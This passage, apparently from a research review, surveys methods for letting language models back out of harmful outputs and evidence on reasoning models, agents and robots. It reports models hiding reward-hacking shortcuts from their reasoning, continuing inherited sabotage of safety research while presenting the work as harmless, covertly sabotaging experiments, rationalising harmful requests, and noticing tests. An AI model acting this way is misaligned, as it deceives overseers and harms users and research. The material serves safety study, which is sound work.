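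Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes its own answers, and a second model, the critic, decides whether they contain violations. The rewards are:

- +1 for a safe answer with no removal
- −1 for an unsafe answer with no removal
- +1 for removing a real violation and continuing safely, coherently and usefully
- −0.2 for removing a real violation and continuing badly
- −0.5 for removing something harmless

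Unlike the reset method's preference pairs, this scheme penalises every needless removal. It still favours caution. Suppose that a passage has a probability p of being a violation, the rest of the answer is safe, and the model can always write a good continuation. The expected rewards are:

keep the passage: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

remove the passage: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.5) = 1.5p − 0.5

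The two are equal when p is about 0.43, so the model does better to remove a passage even when the passage is somewhat more likely to be harmless than harmful.

The researchers tested five Gemma and Llama models. When they inserted harmful text in the middle of an answer, the ordinary models failed 68% to 81% of the time. Supervised training on the new data reduced this to between 3% and 6%, and reinforcement learning brought no further improvement. On harmful requests where the models wrote everything themselves, supervised training left a failure rate of 14% to 17%. As with the reset token, it taught models to correct inserted mistakes much better than their own. Reinforcement learning, which gave the models practice on their own mistakes, closed this gap by reducing the failure rate on these requests to 1% or 2%.

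Preventing the model from removing anything had a much larger effect here than in the reset experiment. The failure rate rose from 1% to 18%, only slightly below the 22% of a model trained by reinforcement learning without removals. The training had taught the model to repair harmful answers far more than to avoid them, which makes sense because a repaired answer earns the same reward as one that was safe throughout. When the researchers blocked removals only in the middle of answers, the rate rose to 7%, so a substantial part of the benefit came from removals well after the opening.

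Training each model took about 800 hours of computing time on a high-end graphics processor. Each correction was about 70 tokens shorter than under BSAFE, which saves around three seconds on a typical service. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed the same. But those tests give a model little reason to remove harmless text, so they don't measure how often it does so in answers on sensitive subjects.

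### When the reader is already reading

In the remaining methods, the surrounding system decides when to delete text. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is designed for answers that appear on the user's screen as the model writes them. The system hides the most recent 40 tokens from the user, and every 20 tokens a separate guard model checks the whole answer so far. If the guard finds harm, the system deletes the hidden tokens, returns the model's stored states to the point before them, and has the model write that stretch again.

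The system can make up to five such attempts. Before each one, it shows the model the request and the faulty answer and asks for a brief self-criticism beginning with an apology. This criticism replaces the deleted text, and the answer continues from there. The user may therefore see an answer break off with an apology, but never sees the deleted text.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 12.3% to 4.5%. Users waited an average of 57 tokens per answer, 40 of them at the start. Answer quality was slightly lower than with deletion and an ordinary second attempt.

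The system can take back only text it is still hiding from the user. If the guard detects the harm only at the fourth step of a set of instructions, the user may already have the first three. Hu and colleagues found that hiding more text worked better than allowing more attempts. Extra attempts stopped helping once the rate of harmful answers fell to about 4.5%, but hiding a longer stretch reduced it to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens. This is probably because an answer often goes wrong some way before the guard detects it. If the system can't go back that far, each new attempt starts from text that already leads towards harm.

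### Rolling back and prompting reflection

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds deletion to a technique for speeding models up. In this technique, a small, fast model drafts the next segment of an answer, and a large one checks its quality and rewrites it if necessary. SafeSpec also adds a small classifier that uses the large model's activations at the end of each segment to estimate whether the text is safe.

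If the estimate is too low, the system deletes the segment and inserts an instruction to check for harm and to refuse if there is any. The small model then drafts 20 alternatives, and the system keeps the one that the classifier rates safest. If each draft independently has a probability p of being safe, the chance that at least one of K drafts is safe is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With 20 drafts, this is about 64% when p is 0.05 and nearly 99% when p is 0.2. A modest increase in p therefore helps a great deal, and the inserted instruction is meant to raise p.

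The researchers used seven sets of requests designed to get around a model's safety training. They ran the full method on Qwen3-32B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, then removed one part at a time. The refusals in the table are responses to harmless requests from XSTest.

| Version | Qwen, harmful | Qwen, refusals | DeepSeek, harmful | DeepSeek, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65% | 1% | 51% | 5% |
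| Delete, draft 20 alternatives, no instruction | 44% | 6% | 45% | 7% |
| Delete, add instruction, draft one alternative | 27% | 8% | 16% | 11% |
| Full method | 7% | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| Refuse whenever the classifier objects | 1% | 73% | 2% | 64% |

The last row shows that the classifier raised at least one false alarm on most of the harmless requests, perhaps because it checks every segment. If it wrongly flagged 12% of segments, an answer with ten segments would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm. In the full method, a false alarm only leads to another draft, so the model can still answer. Deletion therefore has an advantage over stopping outright, because the system can act on weak evidence of harm without refusing every time. But Qwen's refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.

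The method slows the model only slightly on harmless tasks. The speed-up technique made Qwen 2.06 times as fast with the safety check and 2.14 times as fast without it.

The next table shows the methods side by side. The tests used different requests, models and judges, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it removes | Does the model still have the removed text? | Harmful answers, before and after | Main cost |
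|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset token (Llama-3-8B) | Everything so far | Yes | 5.2%, 1.5% | Frequent needless resets |
| BSAFE (Gemma-2-9B) | The faulty passage | Yes, twice | 52%, 9% | Repeated text, poorer chat answers |
| Backtracking feedback | The last X tokens | Yes | 24%, 1% | About 800 hours of training |
| CARE (Qwen2.5-7B) | The last 40 tokens | Only while criticising it | 12.3%, 4.5% | A guard model and a wait |
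| SafeSpec (Qwen3-32B) | The latest segment | No | 65%, 7% | More refusals of harmless requests |

In tests designed to stop models from retracting text, both the reset token and backtracking feedback still reduced harmful answers substantially, though the reset token was much less effective than in ordinary tests.

### Is deletion a form of reanalysis?

After a reset, the model still has the discarded text in its context. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that answers after a reset are almost always safe, and they suggest that the discarded text may even help the model write a safer answer.

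A safe answer after a reset doesn't mean that the model has worked out what was wrong with the discarded text. In every example it learned to imitate, a safe answer followed the reset token. The token may therefore act like a refusal phrase, which makes a safe continuation likely whatever came before. A judge that only labels whole answers as safe or unsafe would also miss small traces of the discarded text, such as a detail repeated in a refusal.

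CARE and SafeSpec remove the harmful text from the context in which the model continues. Fresh attempts without that text still often failed, which suggests it was not the main obstacle to recovery. When Hu and colleagues deleted the hidden text and had the model try again, the rate of harmful answers fell only from 12.3% to 10.1%. SafeSpec without its instruction still failed 44% or 45% of the time, even with 20 drafts to choose from. The request and the earlier part of the answer remained in the context, and they tended to lead the model the same way again. Similarly, extra time with the sentence did not help Ferreira and Henderson's readers if they couldn't see where they had gone wrong.

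In both systems, the improvement depended on a cue, and a simple one was enough. In CARE, starting the new attempt with an apology reduced harmful answers to 6.1%, and asking the model to criticize itself instead reduced them to 5.8%. Using both gave 4.5%, and replacing the apology with "wait" gave nearly the same result. Some of the benefit seems to come from phrases that usually introduce a change of course, as in Tsui's experiments, and some from having the model describe the problem.

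Of these methods, backtracking feedback is the most like repairing a garden-path sentence. After a reset, the model can write a stock refusal unrelated to the earlier text, but when it removes a passage from the middle, it has to keep the good text before it, ignore what was removed, and write a continuation that fits. Readers often repair a garden-path sentence only partly, and a model could likewise remove an offensive claim and then write a conclusion that depends on it. Requiring coherent and useful text discourages obvious failures of this kind, but the critic could miss subtler ones.

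None of these experiments tests the prediction that an abandoned response influences later text less when the system deletes it from the model's context. To test this directly, researchers could give one model a set of harmful openings, each followed by a reset token, delete the opening in half of the cases, and compare how strongly the later text leans towards the discarded content. Ding found that a correction is weaker than removal, which suggests that deletion would help, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that the old text is useful, which would favour keeping it. Both could be right if the model needs the text to identify the mistake but does better without it afterwards. CARE already follows this order. The model sees its faulty answer while it writes the criticism, then continues with only the criticism in view.

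## Can a model recover when the commitment lies in its reasoning or its actions?

Deleting part of an answer protects a user only if the user hasn't read it yet. Reasoning models seem to avoid this problem. They work through a request in a chain of thought before giving the final answer, so they could start badly, notice, and still tell the user nothing harmful. But a reset token can't undo an action taken by an agent, a model that uses tools such as a file editor or a robot arm. In experiments on both kinds of model, they often had a chance to change course and didn't take it. Some reasoning models identified the harm and then found reasons to dismiss it, although training made them much less likely to comply in the end.

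### When the first sentence settles the outcome

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) first tested whether a model's reasoning affects refusal. They gave four open models 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each request, a model wrote five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing reply).

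If a model decides before it starts to reason, answers that share a chain of thought should vary as much as all 25 answers do. If it decides while reasoning, those answers should agree. The researchers used the standard deviation to compare how widely scores spread within each chain and across all the answers. Suppose a model writes two chains of thought, then always refuses after one and always complies after the other. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers and 0 within each chain.

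Fixing the chain of thought substantially reduced the spread in all four models. In gpt-oss-20b, the average spread within a chain was only 0.003. Small groups of answers look more uniform by chance, but only slightly. If a model refused half the time regardless of its reasoning, the expected spread would be about 0.49 across 25 answers and 0.43 within groups of five. For some requests, the actual spread fell from about 0.5 to almost 0.

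To find where the decision forms, the researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. They tested two of the models, each on 32 requests where different chains of thought had led to opposite outcomes. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1 using about 800,000 of its samples. The first few sentences largely settled whether this model refused, and in many cases the first sentence alone did.

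Small differences in that sentence greatly affected compliance. For a request about identity theft, the researchers supplied various opening sentences and sampled 15 continuations of each. The average score was 0.98, almost total compliance, after "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but 0.00 after "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". A second model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.00 and 0.13, so both models may have learned the pattern from DeepSeek-R1.

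"I'm trying to figure out" makes the request the model's own problem, which it would naturally go on to solve, while "Someone is asking me" describes another person's request, so the model would naturally go on to consider how to reply. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because an opening that began "I'm trying to figure out how to educate someone" scored only 0.18 in the first model and 0.58 in the second.

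In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome became clear more gradually. OpenAI had trained this model to reason about written safety policies, whereas the distilled model has no documented safety training of its own. That could explain the difference, though the models differ in many other ways. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests that each model answered inconsistently, so their results don't show that the first sentence usually determines the outcome.

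Weng and colleagues found little internal support for refusal partway through a model's reasoning, but a sharp increase just before the answer began. These findings are compatible because the written reasoning may already contain the decision, and the model may word it as a refusal only when it starts to address the user.

### Recognising the harm and reasoning past it

A model can also recognise in its reasoning that a request is harmful and comply anyway. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) named this behaviour after jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. In self-jailbreaking, the model comes up with the excuse itself, without any such attempt by the user. In one example, a user asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model noted that this was a serious crime and that it needed to be careful. It then wrote,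 "Maybe the user is a security professional trying to test defenses?" and supplied the plan.

Yong and Bach gave 313 harmful requests to nine open models that developers had trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. The models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before that training and 60% to 95% of the time afterwards. Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed reasoning that contained at least one self-jailbreaking sentence, so other causes must account for much of the increase.

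In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had correctly reasoned that the request was harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked three of the models only to label the requests as safe or unsafe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe, so reasoning training had left their ability to recognise harm almost intact.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found the same gap independently. The reasoning models they tested recognised the danger in 94.2% of harmful requests, yet 52.3% of the answers were unsafe. In 39.9% of cases, a model recognised the danger and answered safely. (These figures don't quite fit together. Even if a model had recognised the danger before every unsafe answer, the total would be only 92.2%.)

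They then sorted the excuses that five models used on 2,000 requests. In four of the models, the most common excuse, at 51% to 53%, was that a warning would make the harmful content acceptable. The second most common, at 36% to 42%, was to reinterpret the user's purpose as innocent. In the fifth model, the second excuse was slightly more common than the first. Failure to see the harm accounted for only 1% to 9%. Adding a warning is a particularly poor form of revision, because the response mentions the problem and still gives the user everything.

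Yong and Bach studied how these excuses affect the activations of one model, s1.1-7B. They identified one direction associated with compliance and another with seeing a request as harmful. They took 102 self-jailbreaking examples and had the model rewrite the sentence containing the excuse until it no longer made one. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. The rewritten sentences lowered the compliance score by only 0.2 and raised the perceived-harm score by only 0.1.

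Hauke and colleagues found models whose concern persisted while they wrote a harmful answer. In s1.1-7B, by contrast, the concern seems to weaken as the model makes excuses, so a model that detects harm early in its reasoning may no longer detect it when the answer begins. The measurement could partly reflect the wording, since a sentence about education or fiction may look less harmful whatever the model has concluded about the request. But the perceived-harm signal does influence the outcome, since strengthening it just after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

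These results count against the prediction that a pause or second look helps. Yong and Bach cite an earlier study in which reasoning models became substantially safer when researchers stopped them from reasoning. A model can use extra text to reconsider or to find a reason to continue. Which it does seems to depend on what it learned to do with its reasoning, and most of the training in these studies rewarded solving the given problem.

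### How much safety training does it take?

A small amount of safety training made a large difference. The original s1.1-7B learned to reason from 1,000 examples in science and mathematics. Yong and Bach trained a new version on the same examples plus 50 in which a model reasons carefully about safety. The new version refused more than 95% of harmful requests and matched the original on mathematics and science tests.

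About 37% of the new model's safe outputs still contained a self-jailbreaking attempt in the reasoning. In those cases, the model started to justify the request but then refused, changing course before the user had seen anything. Yong and Bach attribute this to the model becoming less compliant in general. If they are right, the model may have learned only to give excuses less weight, not to spot bad ones.

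Mao and colleagues tried to teach models to change course during their reasoning. In their Safety Backtrack method, a model reasons about a harmful request as it normally would, then adds a check that identifies the problem and leads to a safe answer. They trained the model only on the check and the answer, with the flawed reasoning as context, as in Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. In a second method, Safety Recomposition, they had the model rewrite the flawed part of the reasoning, then trained it on the entire corrected version.

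With Qwen3-8B, the methods performed about equally. Harmful answers to disguised requests from WildJailbreak fell from 38.8% to 8.0% with the added check and 9.2% with rewritten reasoning. With Qwen3-32B, rewriting did better, with 3.2% harmful answers compared with 8.8% for the added check. Both methods mostly preserved the models' scores in mathematics and science, although Qwen3-32B lost about four percentage points on each test with the added check. The models wrote all their own reasoning in these tests, so a model could score well by never starting toward a harmful answer. The results therefore don't show whether practice at changing course makes a model better at it.

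### Practising on the model's own mistakes

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* addresses recovery more directly. Its method, RECAP, inserts flawed reasoning at the start of a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The model must then reach an acceptable answer without an example correction to copy. But the flawed openings are fixed in advance and may not resemble the model's own mistakes.

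*Self-ReSET* addresses this by collecting the model's mistakes during training. While the model reasons about a request, a separate guard model labels each token as safe or unsafe. If it labels two tokens in a row unsafe, the system cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores the text up to and including that token. The model later has to continue from that point. For a harmful request, it gets a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. For a harmless request, it gets the reward only if it answers safely without refusing. The store has limited space and drops its oldest entries first, which keeps the examples close to the mistakes the model currently makes.

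The researchers trained three models on 3,000 requests, half of them harmless. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on Fortress, a set of adversarial requests that were not used to create the training data.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 48.0% | 48.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 66.4% | 74.2% | 62.7% |
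| RECAP (fixed flawed reasoning) | 69.5% | 81.5% | 62.5% |
| Self-ReSET (the model's own flawed reasoning) | 82.4% | 87.7% | 77.2% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no practice at recovery, accounts for a large part of the improvement. Practice on fixed examples of flawed reasoning added 3 points for one model, 7 for another and nothing for Qwen3-8B. Practice on the model's own flawed reasoning added 13 to 16 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. The RECAP figures come from researchers promoting a rival method.

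After Self-ReSET, the models still answered 96% to 98% of the harmless but alarming requests in XSTest, so the improvement did not come from refusing anything that sounded dangerous. Two of them answered more of these requests than before training, and Qwen3-8B answered slightly fewer. By contrast, models given Ma and colleagues' decision training refused about a fifth of the same requests.

Self-ReSET also tested recovery by starting models from pieces of unsafe reasoning of varying length. The trained models recovered about as well from long pieces as from short ones. By contrast, Lyu and colleagues' models failed more often as harmful openings grew longer than the ones in their training. The difference may be that Self-ReSET's models practised on mistakes that occur at many points.

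The models struggled when the reasoning didn't look unsafe. In a test called H-CoT, the inserted reasoning gradually makes a harmful request seem less serious, much like the reasoning a self-jailbreaking model produces on its own. Before training, neither distilled model recovered in any of these cases. After Self-ReSET, the Qwen-based model gave safe answers 23.5% of the time and the Llama-based one 37%. With RECAP, the rates were 2% and 10.5%. So even the best of these methods usually failed when the harm was hard to detect, and training a model to change course can't help if it doesn't recognize that anything is wrong.

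### What happens when training targets the reasoning

Self-ReSET rewards only the final answer. The guard reads the reasoning to choose starting points for practice, but the training does not directly penalise unsafe thoughts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case that is evidence against penalising such thoughts, although doing so might seem a simpler way to prevent them.

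In reward hacking, a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's examination of a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training also acted directly on the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

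A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. Suppose that the signs of hacking track the number of shortcuts, and that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left 11 unmentioned. By the end it would take 126 and leave about 46 unmentioned, roughly four times as many. The number it mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the training signal did not depend on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

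The same thing could happen when developers train models to recover, although reward hacking is different from answering a harmful request and this was one small run. If developers penalise reasoning that considers a harmful answer, they may get a model that still considers it but doesn't write that down. Its chain of thought would then look like a recovery, or like reasoning that never went wrong. Researchers therefore need to check the model's final answer or actions to know whether it has recovered.

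### Inheriting a sabotage attempt

What an agent does can be quite different from what it says. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied one version of this problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes the concern that an AI research assistant inside an AI company could sabotage safety research, making current and future models more dangerous.

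UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports two kinds of test on four Claude models. In 297 scenarios, the models worked alone on research tasks, some of which threatened the tested model's continued operation. None of the models sabotaged the work unprompted. The second test is closer to prefilling. A separate model wrote realistic histories in which an agent had begun to sabotage its task, and the researchers cut them off at various points. The tested model then took over, with the earlier reasoning and actions presented as its own.

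Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. These rates are far lower than those for older chat models after a prefilled harmful answer, but continuing a prefilled answer also gives the user the harmful content they asked for. In the sabotage test, the user wants honest research, and the history is the only thing that encourages the model to continue the sabotage.

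Failing to continue is also a weaker result than recovering. AISI looked at whether a model disclosed and corrected the earlier problems or actively continued, but a model could do neither, finishing the remaining work properly and leaving the damage in place. That Mythos Preview continued in 7% of cases therefore doesn't mean it repaired the damage in the other 93%.

AISI compared the models' private reasoning with what they presented to users. When the inherited history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did this in 5% to 8% of cases. AISI doesn't know why the rates differ so much. Mythos Preview may be better at staying consistent with the history it inherits, since a saboteur who announces the sabotage would soon fail. If so, the concealment is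 also a form of commitment, but nobody has tested this.

Google's model increasingly left its shortcuts out of its reasoning, whereas Mythos Preview described the sabotage in its reasoning but left it out of its reports. A supervisor who could read the reasoning would have caught many of these cases, which the reports alone would not have revealed.

These rates may not apply to the newer models Anthropic has since released. The credential case in the system card for Mythos 5 shows that a later model could still recognise a problem in its own actions and go ahead, although it had begun that attempt itself. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also reports transcripts in which models, without being prompted to, covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline.

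### Does the model know that it is a test?

Opus 4.7's rate of zero is the hardest to interpret. All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when AISI asked them to. In the full paper, Kirk, Souly and colleagues report that a preview version of Opus 4.7 also said notably often, without being asked, that it might be in a test. The result therefore can't show whether Opus 4.7 turns back from sabotage or behaves well when it suspects that someone is watching.

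A model might also change course because it realises that someone else wrote the history. Kirk and colleagues report that this prefill awareness was low in all four models. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test, in which models continued from seriously misaligned actions, and then asked whether the earlier messages were the model's own. The slightly older Opus 4.5, by contrast, said no for 88% of them.

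That figure has no control, because Wang and colleagues couldn't find examples of Opus 4.5 behaving so badly on its own. The model might have disowned such actions even if it had taken them. The results with ordinary coding tasks strengthen this worry. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of the successful work it had done itself. GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim work that had succeeded than work that had failed, which looks more like taking credit than recognising its own work.

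Some models also relied on accidental clues. The software that replayed the histories had inserted hidden formatting tags into messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence, and its answers changed substantially when the researchers removed them. Differences in continuation rates between tests could therefore depend on how neatly the researchers formatted the history.

In controlled experiments on matters of taste, Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model said the text was foreign, while a conflict with the model's preferences mainly affected whether it went back to its usual answer. If this carries over to agents, a model could abandon inherited sabotage because it conflicts with what the model would normally do, whether or not it suspects that another agent started it. Abandoning the sabotage would be good evidence that a model can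 recover after taking over from another agent, which AISI notes could happen in a workplace that uses several models. It would be weaker evidence about an agent that began the sabotage itself, since that agent's preferences presumably allowed it to start.

### Robots that rarely check twice

An agent that acts in the physical world receives new evidence with every step, so it should have more chances to notice a mistake than a model that only writes text. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on five dangerous tasks with a two-armed robot. One task was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The others sounded ordinary but involved hazards, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring ammonia and bleach into the same cup.

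When a user described the objects and asked for instructions in text, the models refused 73% of the time. When the same models controlled a simulated robot by giving positions for its grippers, they refused 19% of the time. Telling the models what the objects were left the rate at 18%, so failure to recognize the objects does not explain the difference. On a real robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials with gripper control. Three of them also ran 252 trials in which they set the angles of the robot's joints, and refused 41% of those.

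Models refused on safety grounds in 214 of these 864 trials, but only 12 of those refusals came after the robot had started the task. Excluding the 202 refusals at the start, models turned back in 12 of 662 trials, or about 2%. In most of these 12 trials, the model changed course when a camera on the robot's wrist showed the object up close. But in 11 of the 12, the sign of danger was already legible in the first image.

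Sun and colleagues conclude that models check for harm once, at the start, and rarely again. The late refusals support this, because the models already had the evidence they eventually acted on. In those cases, the models had trouble noticing the hazard but could stop once they did. However, most of the hazards were in view from the beginning, so the scenes gave models few chances to respond to new evidence. A fairer test of recovery would introduce the danger halfway through, for instance by having a person reach into the robot's path.

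Most of the robots that carried on had not clearly recognised the danger. In the 174 runs in which a model agreed to use the burner, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited these risks in text. One model described the doll as a bag. Other failures came after the model had all the facts. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the ammonia and the bleach in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21. Three times, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the doll for what it was and still attacked it with the knife, although it had refused every such request in text.

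Anthropic notes on its blog that a model that misses the harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and acts anyway. In the burner task, a reminder to consider the possible consequences of each movement before making it could help. In the doll task, GPT-5.6 Sol already had the relevant fact and would have learned nothing new by looking further. The study used one wording per task and few trials for each combination of model and task, so the rates for individual models are rough. Sun and colleagues also point out that models that suspected they were being tested would probably refuse more often, which would make these figures too favourable.

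### When the harm can't be deleted

A model that abandons a bad line of reasoning loses only some time. If it abandons a bad answer, the system may be able to delete the text before the user sees it, and a chatbot may do better without the discarded opening in its context. An action has effects outside the context, and deleting the record of it doesn't undo them. Deletion may even make matters worse, because an agent that has sent a customer list to the wrong person needs that record to warn anyone.

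The timing of a change of course also matters more for agents. Suppose an agent carries out a ten-step task and has a 30% chance of stopping after each step. It will stop at some point in about 97% of attempts. But if the fourth step does the damage, the agent has to stop after one of the first three to prevent it, and the chance of that is about 66%. A test that counts every change of course would make this agent look much safer than it is. Tests of agents should record when the harm happens as well as whether the agent stops.

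Stopping is sometimes the wrong response. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable, and a robot that has already combined two chemicals can't make the room safe by holding still. To change course fully, an agent has to undo what it can, limit the rest of the damage, and tell someone. People can repair only the damage they know about, so the mismatch in Mythos Preview's reports is more serious than one would expect from its 7% continuation rate alone.

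Developers can make some actions reversible. They can have an agent work on a copy of the files, or delay its emails by a few minutes, much as CARE holds back the last 40 tokens of an answer. A person can approve any step that would be hard to undo. A robot can't undo pouring bleach into ammonia, so a check is useful only before it pours.
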